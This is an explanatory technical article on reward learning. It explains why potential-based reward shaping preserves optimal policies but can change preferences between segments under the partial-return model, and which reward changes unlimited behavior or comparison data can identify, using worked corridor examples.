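# Reward changes that preserve optimal policies and reward changes that preserve segment preferences

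## Rewards, segment comparisons and identification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent takes. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Reward learning infers a reward function that would explain evidence about what people want. This evidence may be behavior, such as an expert's demonstrations, or preferences, such as a person's choice between two short video clips of the agent at work.

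Observing optimal behavior or choices between clips usually doesn't identify a single reward function, however much data there is, because many reward functions make the same behavior optimal and many produce the same choices. Whether the two sets of reward functions are the same is a mathematical question that requires some definitions.

### Rewards and optimal behavior

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A transition is one step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′, and its reward is R(s, a, s′). Some states are terminal,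 meaning that an agent that reaches one stays there and collects zero reward from then on.

A corridor of four cells can show how rewards, segment comparisons and identification are related. Each cell's number is its distance from the goal, so cell 3 is at the left end and cell 0, the goal, is at the right end. The agent starts in cell 3 and can move left or right. If it moves left in cell 3, it bumps into a wall and stays in that cell. Every step has a reward of −1, including the bump and the final step into the goal, and the goal is terminal.

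The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where each reward is multiplied by γ once for every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Without discounting (γ = 1), its return would be −3. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the policy "always go left", the agent bumps against the wall forever, and its return at γ = 0.9 is −10.

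Three functions describe how good states and actions are under a policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and only then follows the policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would have done. An asterisk marks the versions that assume the best possible behavior, and two equations tie them together:

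Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)], and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

In the corridor these equations can be solved backward from the goal, where the value is zero. With γ = 0.9 the results are:

| Cell | V* | Q* of right | Q* of left | A* of right | A* of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.71 | −2.71 | −3.44 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −1.90 | −1.90 | −3.44 | 0 | −1.54 |
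| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.71 | 0 | −1.71 |

The last column shows the optimal advantage of going left, which is the return the agent loses by moving left once and acting optimally afterwards. The bump in cell 3 wastes one step. A move left from cell 1 or 2 wastes two, because the agent has to come back. The loss is slightly larger in cell 1 than in cell 2 because the wasted steps come sooner there and are discounted less by γ. No action can have a positive optimal advantage, and the optimal actions are those whose optimal advantage is zero.

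An optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. This is slightly stricter than having the highest expected return, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out. If the agent always started in cell 2, a policy that went right from cells 2 and 1 but left from cell 3 would earn as much as any other, since it would never visit cell 3, but it would not be optimal.

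Many textbooks let the reward depend only on the state and the action. In a fixed environment, this is enough to preserve Q-values, because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states leaves every Q-value unchanged. But Skalse and Abate note that the replacement works for only one transition function at a time. Averaging also removes information that matters for studying preferences, because a person who watches a clip sees the next state that actually occurred.

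### Segments and the partial-return model

A segment is a finite run of consecutive transitions from a longer trajectory, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards along it. Three two-step segments from the corridor serve as examples. In the first, the agent walks from cell 3 to cell 1, for a partial return of −2. In the second, it starts in cell 2, moves left and then bumps into the wall, also for a partial return of −2. In the third, it steps from cell 1 into the goal and stays there on the second step, for a partial return of −1.

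The partial-return model turns these sums into choice probabilities. If G(σ) is the partial return of segment σ, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)])).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring σ₁ are β times the difference in partial return. The positive constant β sets how reliable the choices are. A person picks the segment that ends in the goal over the walk from cell 3 to cell 1 about 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and over 99% at β = 5. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so segment comparisons can determine the scale of the rewards only if β is known.

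The model predicts that the walk toward the goal and the walk into the wall are equally likely to be chosen, at any β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a very similar pair of segments to argue that the model is wrong about people, who would presumably prefer the walk toward the goal. The definitions here concern only what can be inferred from choices that do follow the model.

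The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The model gives every item a score, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, much as with Elo ratings in chess. When the items are segments, adding the same number to every score therefore has no observable effect. The model also cannot represent circular preferences among segments, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of scores can produce them.

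The partial-return model became standard with Christiano and colleagues. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function that made the contractors' answers as likely as possible under the formula above, while the agent trained on the network's current reward estimate. They assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback.

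Two of Christiano and colleagues' choices matter for the theory. They summed rewards without discounting, in effect assuming that people do not care when in a clip something happens. They also compared clips that generally began in different states. Earlier work by Wilson and colleagues had assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to any state, so that both clips could start from the same one. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption and acknowledged that doing so made people's choices harder to interpret.

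By 2022, nearly all recent work on learning rewards from segment preferences assumed the partial-return model, according to Knox and colleagues. Doubts about the model have since become common, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats it as one of two mainstream models, alongside one based on how far a segment departs from optimal action. But it is still the usual assumption, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying note in *SP3O* (2026), where they propose a replacement.

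### What unlimited data can identify

Many reward functions can fit a small dataset. A more basic question is which ones would still fit with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a simple framework for studying this question.

A data source can be modeled as a function f of the reward function R, where f(R) is everything that unlimited data of that kind would show. For demonstrations by a perfect expert, f(R) might be an optimal policy. For segment comparisons, f(R) is the choice probability for every pair of segments, because repeating a comparison without limit would reveal its exact probability. Under the partial-return model, these probabilities show how much the segments' partial returns differ. For example, if β = 1 and people choose one segment 73% of the time, its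 partial return must be about 1 higher than the other's. If people never made mistakes, the same comparison would show only which partial return was higher.

If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no learning algorithm can distinguish R₁ from R₂ using data from f, however much data it has. The function f therefore divides all reward functions into groups whose members have the same value of f. Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of f. At best, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward function. If that group has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable.

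This need not do any harm. Any member of the group can be used to compute an optimal policy, provided that all the members have the same optimal policies. The framework represents whatever one wants to compute from the reward as a function g(R). The source f is adequate for g when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The definition of an "identifiable" preference model in Knox and colleagues is a special case, in which g(R) is the set of optimal policies and the data contain every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, except that their definition also requires the learner to work out the discount factor.

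Adequacy in this sense is all or nothing. A data source that cannot distinguish two reward functions fails equally whether their optimal policies differ in one unimportant state or have nothing in common. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and add that the condition is hard to check outside simple cases. The framework also assumes that the data come from the specified model, though Skalse and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to be exactly true of human data. Its negative results are still informative, because if unlimited, perfectly modeled data cannot distinguish two reward functions, a larger dataset of the same kind will not either.

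### Finer, coarser and incomparable sources

The framework also gives a way to rank data sources. Imagine an agent that makes a single move, left or right, and then stops, and suppose that only four reward functions are possible:

| Reward function | Reward for left | Reward for right | Best move | Best return | Chance that a person prefers the clip of "right" (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 1 | right | 1 | 73% |
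| R₂ | 0 | 2 | right | 2 | 88% |
| R₃ | 1 | 0 | left | 1 | 27% |
| R₄ | 2 | 0 | left | 2 | 12% |

Each of the last three columns could serve as a data source. Someone who sees only the best move can tell R₁ and R₂ from R₃ and R₄, but can't tell R₁ from R₂ or R₃ from R₄. The choice probability is different for all four rewards, so it separates every pair that the best move separates and some more, which makes it the finer source. The best move could not have been the finer one, because it can be computed from the choice probability by checking whether that probability is above or below 50%. Anything that can be computed from a source's output is at most as fine as the source itself.

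The best move and the best return are incomparable, because only the best return separates R₁ from R₂ and only the best move separates R₁ from R₃. Together they pick out a single reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always gives a source finer than either. Which of the two is more useful alone depends on the purpose. One needs the best move to choose a move, and the best return to decide whether the game is worth an entry fee of 1.5.

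Rankings like these hold only relative to a set of candidates. Suppose a fifth reward function pays 2 for left and 3 for right. The difference is 1, as it is for R₁, so the choice probability is again 73% and comparisons cannot separate the two functions, although the best return is 3 under the fifth function and 1 under R₁. Comparisons were finer than the best return for the original four candidates, but they are incomparable with it once the fifth is included. They are still finer than the best move, because going right is the best move under both R₁ and the fifth function.

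In this toy example, each clip shows everything the agent will ever do. A real segment starts partway through a run and usually stops before the end, but the best action in a state depends on everything that can follow. Researchers still usually fit a reward function to segment comparisons and then train a policy on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this tacitly assumes the fitted reward function has the same optimal policy as the true one. To judge whether this is safe, we need to know whether segment preferences leave the same reward functions indistinguishable as optimal behavior does when segments are only parts of a run.

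## Why shaping keeps optimal policies but changes segment preferences

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but lead to different preferences between segments. The standard example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states. Shaping keeps the optimal policies the same, but it can change the preferences of a person who compares segments by summed reward. Someone who had no preference between two segments may become almost certain to prefer one of them, and which one depends on the potential.

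Shaping began as a way to speed up learning. An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so programmers add small rewards for progress. Careless additions change the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

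The corridor has the same weakness. With γ = 1, a bonus of 3 for each step right raises the reward for that step to 2, while the reward for a step left stays at −1. The agent therefore gains 1 from each round trip between two cells and can repeat it forever. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried a similar bonus in small grid worlds with a goal to reach. An agent could collect about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by going back and forth between two neighboring cells, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 agents they trained this way learned the task.

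A potential avoids the problem by subtracting as much reward for a step away from the goal as it adds for a step toward it. If Φ is −3 times the distance to the goal, a step right still adds 3, but a step left subtracts 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

### The shaping theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which added reward terms are guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the term does not have this form, then, as *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, there is a transition function and an original reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it.

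The proof of safety starts from the equation for optimal Q-values:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

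The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so Q\* − Φ satisfies the equation for optimal Q-values under the shaped reward. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the optimal shaped Q-values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

In each state, shaping thus lowers the Q-values of all actions by the same number, Φ(s). The gaps between actions do not change, so the best action stays the best. For example, in cell 2 of the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the Q-values were −1.90 for right and −3.44 for left. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, Φ is −2 there, and the shaped Q-values are 0.10 and −1.44. The optimal advantage of going left is −1.54 in both cases.

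The same identity holds for the Q-values of any policy, optimal or not. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), which preserves the ranking of policies. A nearly optimal policy also falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before.

The guarantee applies to a fixed potential, but many current systems revise their shaping terms during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of such methods and the conditions under which optimality guarantees still hold.

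### Why no other added term is always safe

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof of the theorem's second part. Suppose adding a term F to the reward never changes the optimal policies, whatever the environment and the original reward. This must then hold when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward.

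This rules out most candidates for F. F cannot depend on the action. If F were larger for action a than for action a′ on the same move from s to s′, then choosing a′ would be suboptimal in an environment where both actions always lead to s′.

The discounted total of F cannot depend on the route either. For any two endless routes from the same state, we can construct an environment in which the agent can follow either one with certainty. Both routes must be optimal, so F must have the same discounted total along both. Each state s therefore has a single total, C(s), however the agent behaves. Taking one step and continuing from s′ must also give this total, so C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′). Defining the potential Φ as −C gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

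The stronger conclusion of 1999 follows if the zero reward is replaced with a tiny reward for whichever route receives less reward from F. In an environment that offers only those two routes, this route is the only optimal one without F but becomes suboptimal when F is added.

Ng and colleagues assumed that one knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out some transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a building, often does not make more kinds of reward change safe. Their proof requires only that, where two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. For example, potential shaping is still the only safe addition for someone who knows that the environment is a grid but not where its walls are.

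The theorem is about terms that are safe across many environments and for any original reward. In a single known environment, other changes can also be safe. For example, doubling the penalty for each leftward step in the corridor keeps "go right" optimal, although no potential produces this change. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is safe in every environment, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the amount it adds depends on the original reward.

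### What shaping adds to a segment

Shaping can change comparisons between segments because a segment can stop partway through a run. Consider a segment of three transitions through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Multiplying out gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the potential of s₂. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In a segment of n transitions, every intermediate state cancels in the same way, and the partial return changes by

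γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). This requires γ < 1 and a bounded potential, and the potential is always bounded if there are finitely many states. The return also changes by −Φ(s₀) if the run reaches a terminal state, because the potential there is zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so its actions can't affect this change.

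Skalse and Abate suggest thinking of Φ(s) as credit assigned to state s. An agent that enters a state with high potential receives the credit immediately, and its total reward from then on is lower by the same amount. These two changes cancel over a complete run, but a segment that ends just after the agent enters the state includes only the credit.

The final potential has less weight in a longer clip. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cut off their agents' runs after 324 steps and used γ = 0.99, which multiplies the final potential by about 0.04. In a 25-step clip with the same discount factor, the multiplier would be 0.78.

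The effect on preferences follows directly. Suppose that segment σ runs from s₀ to sₙ in n steps, and segment τ runs from u₀ to uₘ in m steps. Under the partial-return model, shaping changes the log-odds of preferring σ to τ by

β × ([γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)] − [γᵐΦ(uₘ) − Φ(u₀)]).

### Three rewards with one optimal policy

We can see how large this effect can be by adding a fifth cell to the left end of the corridor, at distance 4 from the goal, and setting γ = 1 and β = 1. The agent walks from cell 4 to cell 2 in segment A and from cell 2 to cell 4 in segment B. The table compares the original reward with two shaped versions, whose potentials are minus the distance to the goal and plus the distance to the goal.

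| | Original reward | Φ = −distance | Φ = +distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step right | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for a step left | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward for bumping into the wall | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Partial return of A | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Partial return of B | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Probability of preferring A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Q\* of right in cell 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Q\* of left in cell 2 | −4 | −2 | −6 |

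Under all three rewards, going right is optimal, and in cell 2 it is better than going left by exactly 2. But a person who follows the partial-return model is indifferent between the clips under the original reward, and almost always picks the walk toward the goal under the second and the walk away from it under the third.

Moving right is still optimal under the rewards in the last column, even though a step left gets 0 and a step right gets −2. Each step left adds a step right that the agent has to take later, and if it never turns back, it ends up at the wall, where it gets −1 for each bump.

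Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, and "always go left" never does. This doesn't affect the result in the corridor, because a policy that never reaches the goal loses an average of 1 per step under all three rewards, so its return is always minus infinity.

The probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 depend on the size of the potential. If Φ is −k times the distance, the log-odds of preferring A are 4k. With k = 0.25, the probability is 0.73, and varying k over the real numbers gives every probability strictly between 0 and 1. We therefore can't infer anything from the optimal policy about how a person would choose between these two clips. If we know β, we can distinguish all these rewards by the choice probability for this one pair.

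The potential −distance equals the original reward's optimal value function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that shaping with this potential makes each step's reward equal to its optimal advantage.

An agent may learn much faster from some rewards than from others, even when they have the same optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a grid containing a line of lava with a single gap. Agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path to the goal than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit.

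### When shaping leaves a comparison unchanged

Shaping has no effect on a comparison exactly when γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is the same for both segments. This can happen by coincidence for a particular potential. With Φ = −distance and γ = 1, walks from cell 4 to cell 2 and from cell 3 to cell 1 both gain 2, so shaping does not change their comparison, although most other potentials would. The table covers potentials in general, with σ and τ as before.

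| Segments compared | What shaping adds to σ's lead in partial return |
|---|---|
| Same start, same end, same length | 0 |
| Same start, both end in terminal states | 0 |
| Same start, same length n, different ends | γⁿ[Φ(sₙ) − Φ(uₙ)] |
| Same start, same end, lengths n and m | (γⁿ − γᵐ)Φ(sₙ) |
| Same start, only σ ends in a terminal state | −γᵐΦ(uₘ) |
| Different starts, both end in terminal states | Φ(u₀) − Φ(s₀) |

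If γ is below 1, the comparisons in the two rows with a zero are the only ones that no potential can affect (leaving aside segments that begin in a terminal state). If γ = 1, no potential can affect a comparison between segments that share both endpoints, even if their lengths differ. In this case, comparisons between two segments that each return to their own starting state are also unaffected, because shaping adds zero to each segment's total reward.

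Starting both clips from the same state cancels that state's potential, but the final states can still differ, so shaping can still change which clip is preferred. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally had different starting states as well. Shaping doesn't change preferences between complete runs from the same starting state, such as full language-model responses to the same prompt.

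Shaping can change the preference between two segments of unequal length. Suppose one segment goes directly from cell 2 to cell 1, and another goes from cell 2 to cell 3, back to cell 2 and then to cell 1. With γ = 0.9, their partial returns are −1 and −2.71, so at β = 1 a person prefers the direct route 85% of the time. Now let Φ be −10 in every cell except the goal. Shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step between these cells, which cancels the original reward of −1. Both partial returns become zero, so the person is equally likely to prefer either segment.

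*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). This does not change comparisons between segments of equal length that do not reach terminal states, because both segments gain the same amount.

The goal is a terminal state, and its potential must be zero for shaping to preserve the optimal policy in this example. If shaping added only 1 to the final step, as it does to the others, all rewards in the corridor would be zero and any behavior would be optimal. With Φ = 0 at the goal, shaping instead adds 10 to the final step, making its reward 9. At γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 for every step and a single reward of 9 at the goal are therefore equivalent up to shaping. They still lead to different segment preferences, because under the single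 reward, all segments that stop short of the goal are equally good, however long they are.

Shaping can also make a clip that ends in a terminal state look better than it should. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, potentials were negative everywhere except in terminal states, which included the lava. For an agent halfway to the goal, straight-line shaping added about 0.5 for a step into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Both steps had zero task reward. A person who compared these one-step clips by shaped reward would prefer the lava 59% of the time at β = 1.

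Stepping into the lava is still never optimal, because a run that ends there earns no more total shaping reward than one that reaches the goal. But learning agents also respond to the rewards for individual steps, and straight-line shaping more than doubled the number of lava deaths early in training.

**Undiscounted sums.** All these results assume that the segment's sum uses the same discount factor as the shaping term. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards without discounting, while agents usually maximize a discounted return. In that case the intermediate potentials no longer cancel completely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the undiscounted sum of the shaping terms is

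Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(sₙ)],

which depends on every state along the way. Even two segments with the same start, end and length can then gain different amounts. Take an agent that starts in cell 2, moves one cell and comes back. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −distance, the shaping terms add 0.3 if it went toward the goal and 0.5 if it went away from it.

Over long runs, the difference can reverse a preference. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, an agent that reached the goal in 20 steps under shortest-path shaping would have an undiscounted total of about 2.0, including the task's own reward, while an agent that stayed at the start for all 324 steps would have 3.24. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the totals would be about 1.8 and 0.96, respectively.

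## What unlimited comparisons reveal that behavior does not

Potential shaping is only one of the reward changes that leave behavior unchanged. Skalse and colleagues worked out the complete set of such changes for several models of behavior, and did the same for comparisons. Under the partial-return model, unlimited comparisons of segments determine the reward of every transition that can happen, which no amount of behavior in one environment can do. The additional information does not help an agent act in the environment where the data came from, but it can matter a great deal if the environment or the discount factor changes.

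### What behavior leaves open

An optimal policy shows only which actions are best. The reward functions that fit it can be built with a simple recipe. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state, with zero for terminal states. Give each optimal action an expected reward that makes this value exactly right:

expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s).

Every other action can have any expected reward that makes the left side smaller than Ψ(s). The reward functions built this way are exactly the ones that have the required optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one of these functions to another an optimality-preserving transformation.

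In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, we could choose values of 5, −7 and 100 for cells 3, 2 and 1. Steps to the right from these cells must then have rewards of 11.3, −97 and 100, and steps to the left can have any rewards below 0.5, −11.5 and 106.3. For example, a step left from cell 1 could have a reward of 106, which is more than the 100 for stepping right into the goal. Going right is still optimal, because an agent that goes left has to pass through cell 2 again and lose 97.

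This result assumes that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without that assumption, an action the agent never takes could still be optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behavior. An agent's runs may also show only part of its policy. If the agent always starts in cell 2 and walks to the goal, the rewards in cell 3 can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worth going there.

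An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than one that doesn't, if it makes worse mistakes less often. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA\*(s, a)), where A\* is the optimal advantage. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent in the corridor goes left 33% of the time in cell 3, 18% in cell 2 and 15% in cell 1. Anyone who knows β can calculate from these frequencies how much return each mistake loses. An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time in every cell would reveal only which actions are best.

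A maximum-causal-entropy policy, another common model of noisy behavior, maximizes the expected return plus a bonus for unpredictability. It therefore accounts for its own future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that both policies still determine the reward up to the same two kinds of change, potential shaping and successor redistribution.

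Action frequencies show how far apart the Q-values in a state are, but not how high they are overall, and potential shaping changes only their overall level. Even knowing every Q-value would give only the expected reward of each action, which successor redistribution preserves.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many numbers a policy leaves undetermined when the reward depends only on the state and the action. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues show that, for an observed maximum-causal-entropy policy, each choice of state values gives exactly one reward function that fits. In the corridor, the three cells outside the goal have six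 rewards, and the policy supplies three numbers.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar and stresses that it holds no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general state and action spaces.

### Successor redistribution

Successor redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so an agent that steps right reaches cell 1 with probability 0.8 and stays in cell 2 with probability 0.2. The table shows three ways to reward this action. The last column gives the probability, at β = 1, that a person prefers a one-step clip in which the agent reaches cell 1 to one in which it slips.

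| Reward for reaching cell 1 | Reward for slipping | Expected reward | Chance of preferring the successful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| 0 | −5 | −1 | 99% |
| −2 | 3 | −1 | 1% |

The agent can choose to step right but can't control whether it slips. All three versions therefore give every policy the same Q-values, and no behavior in this corridor can distinguish them. A person who watches the clips sees whether the agent slipped, so the choice probabilities differ between the versions.

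Skalse and colleagues' definition of successor redistribution also covers any change to the reward of an impossible transition, since that transition has zero weight in the expected reward. If every action has only one possible result, as in the original corridor, successor redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions.

### What comparisons determine

For segment comparisons, Skalse and colleagues' proof takes only a few lines. Compare a segment that consists of a single transition with an empty segment, in which nothing happens. The empty segment has a partial return of zero, and the other has a partial return of R(s, a, s′). Under the partial-return model, the probability P of preferring the single transition is

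P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βR(s, a, s′))).

Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

For example, if β = 1 and people prefer a step right to nothing 27% of the time, the step's reward is −1. With γ = 1, shaping changes this reward to 0 if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and to −2 if it is plus the distance. People would then prefer the step 50% or 12% of the time, respectively, so this one comparison distinguishes the three rewards.

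We can repeat the calculation for every possible transition. Impossible transitions never appear in a clip, so their rewards remain unknown.

Comparisons of full runs from the starting states provide less information. If one run serves as the reference for all the others, the choice probabilities show how much each run's return differs from the reference's, but not the reference's own return.

Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, both fit these data. For any state s that the agent can reach, the return under R₁ minus the return under R₂ must be the same for every continuation from s, because we can put the same path from a starting state before each one. Call this difference Φ(s). Then R₂ is R₁ plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and Φ has the same value in all starting states.

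| Unlimited data | Reward changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of full runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes to transitions that the agent can never reach |
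| Exact returns of full runs | Potential shaping with zero potential in all starting states, and changes to transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of all segments | Changes to impossible transitions |

Segment comparisons reveal more about the reward than any kind of behavior in the table, because anyone who knows the reward of every possible transition can calculate how each kind of agent would act. Unlike noisy behavior, they reveal differences in potential between states and a separate reward for each outcome of an action. If β is known, they also reveal the scale of the rewards, as noisy behavior does but an optimal policy does not.

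Full-run comparisons also distinguish the outcomes of an action, but they reveal differences in potential only between starting states. If there is one starting state, they can't detect potential shaping. In the original corridor, the agent always starts in cell 3 and never slips, so unlimited full-run comparisons reveal no more than noisy behavior does.

### When the extra information matters

In a fixed environment, potential shaping and successor redistribution don't change which policies are optimal. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proves that Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behavior is enough to rank all policies by expected return. Someone who only wants an agent to act well in that environment doesn't need the extra detail that comparisons reveal.

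This changes if the agent will act under different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change, successor redistribution can produce any expected reward in the new environment while leaving the expected reward in the old one unchanged. Suppose cell 2 becomes less slippery, so that a step right succeeds 90% of the time instead of 80%. A reward of 21 for success and −89 for slipping keeps the expected reward in the old corridor at 0.8 × 21 − 0.2 × 89 = −1. In the new corridor, it is 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 89 = 10. We could have reached any other number in the same way, because two different probability distributions give two equations that can be solved together.

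The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, and smaller changes in the dynamics require larger rewards to have the same effect. If success became only one percentage point more likely, it would take rewards of 219 and −881 to reach 10. If we knew that all rewards were between −10 and 10, this change could alter the expected reward by at most 0.2. The problem the theorem identifies is therefore most serious when the dynamics change substantially or when nothing limits the learned rewards.

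Larger changes can do harm even when the rewards are small. Skalse describes a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right or in one of the two neighboring diagonal cells, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for moving directly right, and 3 and 1 for the diagonal moves. Trying to move right has an expected reward of 1 under both functions. If the agent stops slipping, it gets 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

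Differences in potential matter when the discount factor changes. Skalse gives the example of an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ either directly or through s₁. If we add 0.9X to the reward for going from s₀ to s₁ and subtract X from the reward for going from s₁ to s₂, the changes cancel at γ = 0.9, so behavior is compatible with any X. At γ = 0.99, the detour loses 0.09X in value, so it becomes worse by 9 if X is 100 and better by 9 if X is −100. Comparing the single step from s₀ to s₁ with an empty segment would reveal X.

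Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action leaves nothing to redistribute, but the reward for an action may then include credit for the state to which the action used to lead. Suppose the agent in the original corridor has two buttons, "left" and "right", and a learner infers the true reward plus shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 times the distance to the goal. In cell 3, the learned reward is 11 for pressing "right" and 2 for pressing "left". If someone then swaps the buttons, the agent should press "left" until it reaches the goal, but the learned reward makes it optimal to press "right" in cell 3 forever and collect 11 for each bump into the wall.

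### Behavior in several environments

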